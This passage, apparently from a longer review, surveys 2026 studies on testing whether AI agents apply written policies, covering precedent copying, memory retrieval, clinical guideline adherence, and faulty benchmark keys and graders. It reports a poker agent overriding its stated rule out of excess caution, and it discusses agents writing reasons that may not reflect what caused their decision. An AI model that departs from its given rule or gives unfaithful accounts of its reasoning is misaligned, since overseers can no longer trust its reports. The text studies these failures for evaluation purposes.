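Models can also confuse jurisdictions. *CrossLex* (2026) reports that when models apply different legal systems to the same facts, they often reach plausible conclusions but attribute them to the wrong system.

### Copying the outcome or comparing the facts

A system that decides a case the same way as a precedent may have compared the facts or just copied the outcome. To tell these apart, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of past cases independently in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*.

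They paraphrased nine public policies, including Best Buy's rules on returns and the refund rules of Steam, a video game shop. They then wrote requests and kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one, two or three of four tries. For each request, they wrote three near-copies that the policy would approve and three that it would deny. The model received the policy, the request and one of these sets as past cases. The cases were all recorded as approved, all recorded as denied, or shown without outcomes.

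In one request, a customer who bought a game nine days ago and has played it for three hours wants a refund because an update removed its cooperative mode. The policy guarantees refunds within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. The deniable near-copies are past cases with the same complaint and a serious obstacle to a refund, such as a ban from the game or a purchase 200 days ago. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when these cases were recorded as denied, and in all six when they were recorded as approved.

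The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests, each tried six times. When given no past cases, it approved them 55.1% of the time.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Approvable facts | Deniable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

DeepSeek's approval rate varied with both the facts (across each row) and the outcomes (down each column), so it did not simply copy outcomes or compare only facts. Changing the outcomes from denied to approved raised approval by 41.7 percentage points on average. With no outcomes shown, replacing deniable facts with approvable ones *lowered* approval by 26.2 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the effects were 32.7 and 21.0 points, in the same directions. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 only for the effect of outcomes, and only on invented policies, where its approval rate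 shifted by 30.9 points.

Not all of the outcome effect is blind copying. If Steam had really refunded a banned player, a player with the same complaint and no ban would have an even stronger claim, as in Horty's result model. The deniable cases that were correctly recorded as denied are better evidence of copying. Because the ban distinguishes the cases, a banned player's denial is little reason to deny a player without one. Yet adding the correct outcomes to these cases cut approval from 59.2% to 28.7%.

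The effect of the facts is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may respond to what the request lacks compared with the approvable cases. Alternatively, strong cases may raise the standard the model applies, whether or not the request lacks anything that matters.

Three people judged 40 of the requests to check whether the lower approval rate was a move towards the right answer. Approvable facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on the requests that people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny, so the model was not just correcting a tendency to approve too many requests.

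### Cases borrowed from another request

In a further experiment with DeepSeek, Yao and colleagues replaced a request's near-copies with those of another request under the same policy. The table shows the percentage-point change in approval.

| Change to the past cases | Request's own near-copies | Another request's near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes changed from denied to approved | +42.7 | +9.0 |
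| Deniable facts replaced with approvable ones | −29.0 | −22.3 |

The model evidently copied outcomes much less when the past cases were not near-copies, and the remaining 9 points are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Giving more weight to closer cases is sensible only up to a point, because near misses are also close cases. The correctly recorded denials show that the model can carry over an outcome despite a decisive difference.

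Yao and colleagues caution that the borrowed cases also differ in their facts and in the rules they rely on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity. It also does not show why approvable facts lower approval. That would require approvable cases that reveal nothing the request lacks. For 52 of the 65 requests, every approvable borrowed case relied on a rule that the request's own near-copies also used. The researchers have also not tested past cases found by searching a real stream of requests.

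Changing the outcomes of borrowed cases had a small effect on requests that were not close calls. It raised approval by 4.0 points across 72 such requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, compared with 11.5 points for the close calls in the same experiment.

When recorded outcomes do affect decisions, an error in the shop's records can lead to more errors. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again before showing it to the system. With a quarter of the recorded outcomes reversed at random, the wrong records shifted decisions by 15.7 points. Deciding the cases again reduced this shift by an estimated 31–50%, short of the planned 70%, because the checking model also made mistakes.

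### When precedents improve decisions

Precedents can also make decisions more accurate. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read text and return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. The models had to decide whether a post broke a rule and, if so, which one. They received all the written rules, either alone or with the five most similar past posts and the decisions on them. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer.

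| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

With precedents, Jev identified the broken rule in 62.3% of violating comments in the large Reddit communities, up from 37.1% without them. It cleared 67.8% of acceptable comments, nearly the same as the 68.3% without precedents, so the gain did not come from flagging more comments indiscriminately. Laya's results on Reddit changed little, so the benefit depends on the model.

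Much of Jev's gain may still come from copying. In another version of the Facebook test, Mazzoni and Failla removed the written policies and replaced their names in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev could learn what each code prohibited only from the examples, but it chose the right code, or correctly found no violation, 52.5% of the time. This score is not directly comparable with the 51.6% in the table, because Jev had fewer answers to choose from when only the codes in the retrieved posts were available. But it suggests that matching a post to similar ones and reusing their labels can work about as well as having the written policies too.

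Copying past decisions works when similar posts usually deserve the same decision. To test whether Jev also handles exceptions correctly, a tester could pair two posts that share a closest precedent, one differing from it in an irrelevant detail and the other in a decisive one. The tester would also need to check the past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents can reproduce earlier inconsistency or bias, and a test that takes its answer key from the same body of decisions would reward a model for repeating those flaws.

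## Finding out which step failed

Suppose Owen gets a full refund for the kettle he opened. The shop's accounts show only that it paid him, which could have happened in several ways. The search may have missed the refund rule, leaving the agent to rely on a general idea that shops take goods back within a month. The agent may have had the rule but decided that a kettle Owen boiled once still counts as unopened. Or it may have correctly decided to refuse him and then entered his order number while paying Ruth. A better search would fix only the first fault, a clearer condition in the rule only the second, and a check in the payment tool only the third.

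One way to find the failed step is to compare each step with its own correct answer. The tester checks which passages the search returned, what the agent concluded about the box, and which order number it sent to the payment tool. This requires a log of the steps and a correct answer for each one.

Another way is to replace one step's result with a correct one, run the case again, and see whether the error disappears. The table shows what would happen to Owen's refund.

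| Original fault | Tester supplies the rule | Tester supplies the rule and the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the rule | Refused | Refused |
| The agent misjudged the condition | Paid | Refused |
| The agent entered the wrong order number | Paid | Paid |

The table assumes a single fault. If the search missed the rule and the agent would have misread it anyway, supplying the rule does not stop the refund, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the search had worked. Supplying an input can also make a step easier than it is in real use. If the prompt contains only the refund rule, the agent doesn't have to work out which rule matters, whereas a real search might return that rule among nine others.

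### A fact that never reaches the model

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to study agents' memories. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the agent should warn the user, but the two messages have no words or topic in common. The paper illustrates the same problem with a user who mentions a cat and later asks about lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats.

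An agent that gives the recipe without a warning may never have stored the allergy, may not know what macarons contain, or may have stored the allergy without retrieving it for this request. Li and colleagues have a control for each explanation:

- They ask directly what the user is allergic to, which tests storage.
- They put the memory in the prompt next to the request, which tests the model's knowledge of the world.
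- A model judge checks whether the allergy was in the text that the answering model received, without seeing the answer.

Each fact came up in the ninth of 47 conversations, so 38 more followed before the test. The table shows results for some of the systems, all of which used GPT-5-mini to write the answers. The plain search looks through the raw conversations. A-Mem and MemoryOS are two of the six memory systems in the study.

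| Source of the memory | Direct question answered | Fact reached the model on the indirect request | Indirect request answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied in the prompt | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| Plain search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |

MemoryOS scored highest of the six memory systems, at 14.4%. The model usually had the necessary knowledge, since it answered 84.0% of the requests correctly with the memory in view. Most systems could also produce the fact when asked for it directly. They therefore failed mainly at retrieving it when the request was indirect. More searching did not help much, as one system that could plan and run up to 15 rounds of searching answered at most 7.2% correctly.

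The scores are low partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They started with 1,000 candidates and discarded 700 because the memory matched the request so obviously that an ordinary search could have found it. The remaining requests are difficult, so the scores do not measure how often memory fails in everyday use.

Li and colleagues then replaced the search with a file of up to 200 lines about the user. A model rewrote the file after each conversation and put all of it in the prompt. This raised the score to 68.8%. The system also answered 98.4% of the direct questions, so the file almost always contained the fact. Most of the remaining gap to 84.0% probably comes from requests where the fact was in the prompt among many others and the model did not connect it to the request. The 84.0% control could not reveal this problem because it supplied only the relevant memory.

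Some correct answers did not come from memory. The judge was supposed to give credit only if the fact had reached the model, yet one system scored 8.8% even though the fact had reached it in only 0.8% of cases. An expert who reviewed 100 of these judgments found 15 mistakes, all of which gave credit wrongly. In one, the agent had not retrieved the user's allergy but added a general warning that macarons contain almonds. The warning helps a user with an allergy either way, but a tester who saw only the answer would conclude that the memory had worked.

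When Li and colleagues graded the answers alone, the best retrieval system scored 29.6% and the model with the memory in its prompt scored 85.6%, so the gap remains large. They also point out that the memory should make a difference in every case in the benchmark, so the benchmark does not penalise needless warnings.

### A condition lost along the way

*MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) checks the steps of a memory system one by one. Part of the benchmark uses rules about what someone does under a certain condition. For example, a character named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The system reads a short essay containing this rule and other facts about Sylas, and must later say whether he would draw a map when he has just been meditating.

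In the easier version of the test, one sentence states the whole rule. In the harder version, the behaviour, the condition and the link between them are in three separate sentences with other material in between. A model judge then goes through four checks, which for the harder version are:

1. **Storage.** The memory mentions both the behaviour and the condition somewhere, even if it attaches them to the wrong person.
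2. **Summary.** The condition is still precise enough to decide a case, and the memory links it to the right person.
3. **Retrieval.** Both the behaviour and the condition reached the answering model, in one entry or spread over several.
4. **Reasoning.** The model used them to give the right answer.

Each case gets the label of the first check it fails. The third check requires both halves of the rule because either half alone can mislead. In one case, a character called Eldon dances a victory jig after the guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. The system retrieved a memory of the thumbs-up but nothing about the jig, and the model answered that Eldon was too modest to dance. A refund agent that retrieves "refund kettles in full" without "if unopened" would make the opposite mistake and pay Owen.

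Conditions can also become too vague before retrieval. One character builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes mentioned the clockwork figures and a motivation chart but left out the threshold, so the model could not determine whether 5 out of 10 was enough. In another case, the model received the whole rule but still answered incorrectly. The rule was that a dog barks at passers-by only from an upstairs balcony, but the model predicted that he would probably bark when he was downstairs because he might run up.

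In the harder version, all four memory systems mostly failed at the summary stage. Retrieving more memories helped little, because a search cannot find a detail the system did not keep. Using a stronger model inside the memory system did not generally help either.

Garg and colleagues also replaced a step, testing a system that stores every conversation word for word and so cannot lose a condition by summarising. It did best on the conditional rules and worst on tasks where the answer depends on several facts from separate conversations. Storing everything thus removed one kind of failure but made it harder to retrieve all the facts a task needs.

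The labels are less precise about where a condition disappeared. Garg and colleagues count the loss of a qualifying condition as a summary failure. But under the judge's instructions, a memory that no longer mentions the condition at all fails the storage check first, even if the summary removed it. The boundary between the first two labels therefore depends on how the checks are worded. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that when a system writes nothing, they cannot tell which operation failed.

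People reviewed 364 of the judge's labels and disagreed with six, all of which confused neighbouring steps. None of the 364 was a reasoning failure, so this review does not show how well the judge recognises one. A case that fails at retrieval never reaches the reasoning check, so a low count of reasoning failures may partly reflect how many cases stopped earlier.

### Recognising a guideline and following it

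Medical benchmarks often test separately whether a model knows a guideline and whether it follows it. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it.

In the recognition task, the model being tested reads the conversation and has to identify the recommendation. In the adherence task, it gets the same conversation cut off just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and has to write the next reply. A model judge then decides whether the reply agrees with the recommendation. The table gives the results for four of the eight models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

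| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 21.8% |

Across the eight models, recognition ranged from 71.1% to 89.6% and adherence from 21.8% to 63.2%. Tan and colleagues conclude that models recognize many guidelines that they cannot apply.

The two tasks do not isolate that difference. In the recognition task, the clinician has already applied the recommendation, so a model could identify it by reading carefully, even if it had never seen the guideline. In the adherence task, the model has to remember the recommendation, notice that it applies and act on it, and a low score could come from a failure at any of these steps. GPT-4o recognised slightly more recommendations than GPT-5 but followed far fewer, so the recognition score is a poor predictor of whether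 a model will follow recommendations.

In a third version of the task, the tester could supply the recommendation along with the shortened conversation and ask for the next reply. If the model then followed the recommendation, it had probably failed to recall it earlier. If it still didn't, the model had misjudged the situation or failed to act. A fourth version could supply a recommendation that does not apply, to catch models that follow whatever text they are given.

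The gap was wider for the 6,632 recommendations where an error could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 recognised 86.9% of these and followed 61.3%. All eight models recognised a higher share of these recommendations than of the full set but followed a lower share.

The judge was sometimes lenient. One guideline recommends a particular drug for an eye cancer, but GPT-4o's reply said only that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option. The judge counted this as following the guideline because the drug is a kind of immunotherapy. In the four-step scheme for the refund desk, this would be like crediting an agent with the right action when it had only said that some customers get refunds.

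### The same facts with different decision-makers

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) describes a system that plans lung cancer treatment and separates reading the facts from applying the rules. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts. An ordinary program then works out the cancer's stage and which of nine treatment scenarios applies. The model then writes a plan using the guideline for that scenario.

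Because the steps are separate, Lu and colleagues could change one at a time. In one experiment, they gave a program and a language model the same patient facts and cancer stages and had each choose the scenario.

| Who chose the scenario | Correct scenario | Correct broad group | Correct scenario when the cancer had spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% | 4.9% |
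| Model with the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% | 52.1% |
| The same, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 93.3% | 11.0% |
| Program | 79.9% | 94.2% | 86.8% |

The model and the program had the same facts, so misread records cannot explain the gap between them. The model had trouble applying the conditions. With step-by-step reasoning, it found the right group of scenarios as often as the program did, but it was much worse at choosing between similar scenarios within a group. The correct answers came from software that searched clinicians' plans for keywords, so some apparent errors may be mistakes by that software or reasonable departures from the guideline.

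A second experiment kept the program but gave it worse inputs. The program chose the right scenario in 67.0% of cases when it had the full list of facts, a separate step for staging and a program to calculate the stage. It was right in only 24.7% of cases when it had a free-text description of the patient and the model's own guess at the stage. Likewise, a refund program would pay Owen every time if the model recorded his box as unopened, however well the rule was written.

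Lu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of guideline affects the final plan. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the correct cancer stage. When the program selected the guideline, the model's plans scored 65.5 out of 100 for agreement with the reference plans. When the model received all nine guidelines instead, the score fell to 49.8.

That loss could come partly from having to choose and partly from having eight unsuitable guidelines in the prompt. In another variant, which helps separate the two, the model chose a scenario first and was then given only the guideline for it. The score fell by just 4.7 points, so most of the loss seems to come from having the other guidelines in the prompt while the model wrote the plan.

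In Sun and colleagues' Wikipedia test, supplying every rule did much less harm. Rules for neutral writing can often apply together, whereas these guidelines prescribe different treatments for different patients. The result also comes from a small model, and a larger one might be better at ignoring the other eight guidelines.

### Unknown facts and a second check

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* describes a system, VerClin, that records more about why a guideline did or did not match. VerClin turns each guideline's conditions and exclusions into logical statements and compares them with evidence from the patient. The evidence can support a statement, contradict it, do both or leave it unknown.

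Distinguishing "unknown" from "contradicted" helps locate a failure. In the paper's example, a man with chest tightness has a normal first blood test for heart damage, but he has also just taken a 13-hour flight and has a sore calf, which could point to a blood clot. The normal test does not contradict the guidance on clots, so that guidance should stay under consideration. At the refund desk, a log entry of "not clearance" for Samir's kettle points to a wrong fact, while "unknown" shows that nobody checked whether it was on clearance.

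Guidance whose written condition matches a case may still be unsuitable for it, as with the careless staff note that covered opened kettles. VerClin therefore has a second check, in which language models acting as different medical specialists judge whether each matched guideline applies. The system keeps the guideline if at least one of them accepts it fully or partly.

Among guidance that had passed the formal match, the specialists rejected at most 1.1% of what was written for the case at hand and between 13.0% and 20.1% of what was written for other cases, depending on the benchmark. This is the desired pattern, but it doesn't show that the rejections were right. Guidance written for another patient may well apply to this one, and no clinician labelled which guidance applied. The researchers had also refined the system using its failures on the same benchmarks.

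VerClin's log is less useful at the last step, where a model is told to include the accepted guidance in the final reply but nothing checks that it does. A tester can use the log to trace a guideline through matching and screening, but has to compare the guideline with the reply to find out whether the patient received the advice.

### Making an agent state its facts and its rule

Many agents have no separate program for applying rules, so a tester may have to ask the agent to write out its steps. Wang (2026) did this with poker in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. The tester can compare the agent's estimate of a player's chance of winning with a computer's estimate, made by simulating how the remaining cards might fall.

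Before each move, the agent had to write down four things: its chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule, and its decision. The pot odds are

pot odds = cost of staying in / (pot + cost of staying in).

If it costs 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (pay to stay in without raising).

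Wang could then separate three kinds of error. If the agent's estimate of its chances differed from the simulation's by more than 0.15, the agent had misread the situation. If its figures were reasonable but its decision did not follow from them, it had misapplied the rule. The remaining cases were close to a threshold. The table breaks down the errors Wang could classify, 653 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 466 for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

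| Type of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of the chance of winning | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

The two models would need different remedies. A tool that calculates the chance of winning would address the largest group of errors for both, but Haiku would still misapply the rule in many cases. In one case, it gave its chance of winning as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. By its own figures it should have raised, but it called because its hand was only of "marginal strength".

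Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. Random mistakes in comparing numbers would err in both directions, so the model seems to have been overriding the rule. When Wang tested this by telling it to apply the rule mechanically, without worrying about weak hands, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Some of the remaining caution might be good poker, since the rule ignores much of what a skilled player considers. Whether an override counts as an error depends on how much discretion the agent has, as with the refund on day 31.

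The last step, carrying out the decision, rarely failed. Haiku's action differed from its stated decision in 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek's in 1.4%. But when Wang used a program to extract Haiku's decision from ordinary prose, the apparent rate was 26.4%. The program often picked up an option that the model had mentioned and rejected, so a tester who relied on it would have mistaken measurement errors for agent failures.

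The same format would suit the refund desk. Before paying anyone, the agent would write down whether the box was open, how many days had passed, whether the item was on clearance, which rule applied and what it had decided. In Owen's case, a record of "unopened" would point to a misread fact, and "opened, refund in full" would point to a misapplied rule. If the agent wrote "opened, refuse" but paid him anyway, that would point to the payment step.

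### Whether stated reasoning shows the real cause

These lines are evidence of the cause only if the agent's decision depended on them. An agent might be inclined to pay Owen because he is upset, and then write "unopened" to make the payment fit the rule. The error would look like a misread fact in the log, but giving the agent better information about the box might not change its decision.

This possibility is worth taking seriously because a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which Wang cites, found that irrelevant features of a question swayed models' answers without being mentioned in the models' explanations. Something similar could have happened in Wang's own results. When DeepSeek's estimate of its chances was far off, it was too low about four times out of five. The model may be bad at estimating, or it may have the same caution as Haiku but express it in its estimates instead of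 in how it applies the rule. Its low rate of misapplication is consistent with both explanations.

Replacing a step could show which one failed. The tester would give DeepSeek the correct chance of winning, instead of its own estimate, and see whether it still played too cautiously. If the caution disappeared, the estimates had probably caused it. If DeepSeek then began to misapply the rule as Haiku does, the estimates were probably not the cause.

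A tester can also alter the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes to see whether the answers changed. At the refund desk, the tester could change "opened" to "unopened" in the agent's notes and let it continue from there. If it still refused Owen, the refusal did not depend on that line alone. But the agent might have reread his message and noticed the discrepancy, so the tester would have to change the fact there too.

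Asking for written steps may also change the behaviour under test. An agent that has to write down whether the box is open may check it when it otherwise wouldn't. Wang acknowledges this risk, and one comparison provides weak evidence for it. Haiku made the reference move in 62.1% of decisions when it wrote out its steps, and in 54.6% in another run where it had a similar rule but wrote nothing down. The two runs also differed in the rule's wording and in the other players, so writing out the steps may not explain the whole difference. A tester can measure the effect by running the same cases with and without the written steps.

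A contradiction between an agent's written steps is informative even if those steps did not cause its decision. If a rule allows a full refund only for an unopened box and the agent writes "opened, refund in full", its answer is inconsistent. Agreement between the steps is weaker evidence, because the agent could have decided first and written the other steps to match.

The evidence is stronger when the next step receives only the written facts. In Lu and colleagues' system, the program that selects the scenario never receives the patient's record, so its choice can depend only on the listed facts. A shop could build its payment tool the same way, with the agent entering the facts in a form and a program applying the refund rule. If Owen still got his money, the form would show whether the agent had entered a wrong fact or the program had a faulty rule, but not why the agent had entered a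 wrong fact.

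## Checking the answer key and the grader

Every test of fit depends on an answer key, in which someone has decided which guidance applies to each case. Deciding is easy for the four kettles, but real policies are longer and real cases are messier. The decision can be wrong or rest on facts the system never received, or the policy may allow more than one answer. Even when the answer key is right, the program or model grading a response can misread it.

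In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) looked for such faults in nine public benchmarks that require a system to apply written rules to cases. They report at least one problem in each.

### A missing zero and a deleted decimal point

One of the nine is *RuleArena*, whose basketball problems Sun and colleagues used to test their search. Its tax problems supply tax forms and a taxpayer's figures, and ask how much the taxpayer owes or gets back. One line of the form says to subtract the taxpayer's credits from the tax and to enter zero if the result is negative. The program that calculated the reference answers left out the zero. With *t* for tax before credits, *c* for credits, *o* for other taxes and *p* for payments, the two calculations are

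program: (t − c) + o − p

form: max(0, t − c) + o − p.

In one case, the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192. Subtracting the credits gives −$1,090, which the form replaces with zero. The taxpayer's other taxes exceed the payments by $703, so $703 is owed. The answer key left out the replacement with zero and gave a refund of $387, so the test marked a model wrong for following the form. Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

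The second fault is in the scorer. LegalBench, a collection of tests of legal reasoning, includes 96 test questions about how much tax someone owes. For a response *p* and a reference answer *r*, its scorer accepts the response if

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1,

which allows an error of about 10%. But the scorer deletes decimal points before it reads the amount. When the reference was $259,487, a model answered $259,487.13, which the scorer read as 25,948,713 and rejected. It would have accepted $2,594.87, an answer 100 times too small. The formula also makes it impossible to get credit when the reference is zero, because *p* would have to lie between 0.09 and 0.11 and the scorer reads only whole numbers. Four of the 96 questions have a reference of zero.

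Xiao and Cai collected one response per question from three models and marked the same responses before and after each correction.

| Model | Tax forms, original key (of 300) | Tax forms, corrected key | LegalBench, original scorer (of 96) | LegalBench, corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 9 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 8 | 88 |

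On LegalBench, the correction raised every model's score by more than 80 percentage points. The original scores had made the models look almost unable to apply tax law. The tax-form correction could move a score by at most 9 points, because it changed only 27 answers, but it cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 cases to 4.

Grading against a corrected answer key still checks only the final amount. In one tax case, Gemma added five credits and got $8,841 instead of $7,841. Both totals exceed the tax of $6,382, so the form gives zero either way, and Gemma's final answer was correct despite the addition error.

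Errors can cancel out in the same way inside an answer key. In a case from DeonticBench, another of the nine, a taxpayer, Alice, supports her father, Bob, and the law grants a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, but still gets the correct total of $4,000. Running the program again would not expose the error, because the total would be the same. The error would matter to anyone who reused the program to explain the law or to train a model.

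A faulty answer key can also mislead testers who look for a failed step by giving the model the answer to an earlier one. OpenExempt, a benchmark on which property a bankrupt person can keep, gives models some intermediate amounts already worked out. The program that produced them counts each exemption only once, even where its own notes allow a married couple to claim it twice. In 69 cases that Xiao and Cai adapted from the benchmark, Haiku got 50 right with the original amounts, 68 with corrected ones and 69 with none. A tester who trusted the original amounts would have blamed Haiku's later reasoning for errors those amounts caused. The other two models lost only a few cases this way.

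### Graders that check too little

A grader may fail to check the decision about whether a rule applies. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether each request fits a $10,000 budget. The grader searches the messages for the three totals but does not check the budget verdicts. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals and all three verdicts reversed, and the grader gave them full marks. When they changed one total by a dollar in otherwise correct replies, the score fell to 0.25. A refund test with this fault would check that the reply to Owen quotes the right price, but not whether it offers him a refund.

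A grader may also check a different rule from the one in the policy. In an office-scheduling task from WorkArena++, the manual allows at most one hour between certain requests, but the grader accepts gaps of up to 24 hours.

The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about British government guidance, has a fault. It leaves unanswered questions out of the average, so a system can score higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. Gemma produced no valid entry in the answer file for 53 of 285 questions. Counting those as zero lowered its score from 58.0% to 47.2% and moved it from second to last among the three models. An agent that crashed whenever a case resembled Owen's would benefit from the same fault.

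A check that is too strict causes the opposite error and fails correct work. An early version of the τ banking test included the log of the agent's lookups when it compared the bank's records. Xiao and Cai replayed a reference solution with one harmless lookup of the customer's accounts added, which the early version failed and the repaired version passes. In a test of whether guidance fits the situation, this fault penalises agents for checking the facts.

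### When the case does not settle the answer

Xiao and Cai call a reference answer *unsupported* when the policy, question and case that the model sees do not justify it. They call a decision *underdetermined* when those materials leave the outcome open. Neither finding shows that the opposite answer is right.

Suppose the answer key lists refusing Samir a refund as correct, but nothing in the test shows that his kettle came from the clearance shelf. Changing the answer to "refund in full" would not fix the key, because nothing shows that he paid full price either. The test doesn't give enough information to decide, so the best response is to look up the order.

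An answer in the key can be true even when the supplied text doesn't support it. One LegalBench question asks whether a taxpayer owes $24,056 under a particular section of the tax code. The full statute confirms the amount, but the excerpt given to the model stops just before the tax rates. A model that answers correctly must have known the rates or guessed, so its answer is not evidence that it can apply the excerpt.

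In a ConditionalQA case, an employer announces 25 redundancies without a full consultation, and the question is whether it is acceptable not to hold one. The answer key has an unconditional yes, although under the guidance employers should "always consult employees in a redundancy situation". Xiao and Cai reject that answer but do not change it to a no. The employer may have consulted some of the staff, and the case leaves out facts about timing that affect what the law requires.

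Sometimes the rules themselves are incomplete. *RuleArena*'s airline problems require calculating the total cost of a trip, including baggage fees, but the rules do not specify which of a passenger's bags should receive the free allowances. In one case, the total can be $1,019 or $949 depending on how the allowances are assigned. The key uses $949, but a model that answered $1,019 may have applied every stated rule correctly.

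### Identical cases with different labels

A program can find some of these problems without understanding the policy, by searching for test items that give the model identical input but have different reference answers. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if a web agent broke a policy, given the policy and a summary of what the agent did. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels, involving 780 of the benchmark's 59,997 records. For example, one policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent clicks a "Products" link when the risk is high. Two records with this policy list the same 18 actions, but one is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation".

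The conflict alone does not show which label is right. Someone may have mislabelled one of the records. Or both labels may be correct for the original runs, if the user confirmed the click in only one of them and the summary left that out. In that case, what the model sees supports neither label. Adopting the more common label in each group could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

In ShARC, a model can answer a question about a rule or ask for more information. Two records contain the same question about eligibility for a benefit programme but have conflicting answer keys. One key is to ask whether the user is Native American, and the other is "No". They conflict because the second key depends on a note that the model never receives, which says the user is not Native American.

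These conflicts have little effect on PolicyGuardBench scores. The test set in the stricter of its two releases has 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input will fail to match at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, or about 0.5%. But the search finds only exact duplicates, so if summaries often omit the deciding fact, it misses many other records with the same defect.

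These figures don't estimate the error rate of policy benchmarks in general. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect, then checked every record for some faults and only selected cases for others. They used language models to help compare answers with policies, and no tax or employment specialist reviewed the results. An item they did not flag may still be wrong. Some suspected errors were false alarms. One proposed correction would have changed a yes to a no in a case about appointing a deputy. Xiao and Cai rejected it because a rule that a court must make the appointment does not prohibit appointing that person.

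### One document behind the training and the marks

A model that applies the written rule can answer differently from a faulty key, as the three models did over the missing zero, but a model trained on material from the same source as the key may repeat the key's error.

In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained a small model to make debt-collection calls in Thailand. Thai law forbids collectors from revealing a debt to unrelated people, so the agent has to confirm who it is talking to before it mentions the debt. Each creditor's procedure is a machine-readable file that generates the agent's instructions, its software tools, the example conversations for training and the checks in the test.

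The researchers trained the model on 2,506 conversations from 297 generated procedures and tested it on 43 scenarios from four procedures that were not in the training data. It passed 15 scenarios before training and 40 afterwards. Before training, the model passed 97–100% of the checks that depend on the conversation, such as whether it recorded what the caller said, but only 67–71% of the checks that depend on the procedure, such as whether it used the required tools and recorded the right outcome. Training raised the pass rate on the procedure checks to 93–100%.

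These scores measure how well the agent's answers match the file. Suppose someone at the refund desk enters the refund limit as 300 days instead of 30. The training examples then train the agent to refund Petra, who came on day 41, and it earns a mark on the test for doing so. An agent that applied the real limit would lose the mark. Testing on procedures the model has never seen does not solve this, because the answer key for each new procedure also comes from its file.

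Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues recognised the risk and audited their files and the tests derived from them. They found 11 defects, only eight of which had shown up in the test scores. The other three included procedures that recorded a call as successful when the customer said nothing. The most serious defect did show up in the scores. In about 1% of the generated conversations, the agent told a caller the balance without having checked their identity.

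The checking program covers only eight of the 35 constraints in a typical procedure from the study. The other 27 are ordinary prose that the model reads but nobody marks, so errors in them can go unnoticed too. The researchers accept that following the file is not the same as obeying the law, since each file contains one creditor's interpretation of the law. To find the remaining errors, someone would have to work from the law itself and write the expected outcomes without looking at the file.

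### Language models as judges

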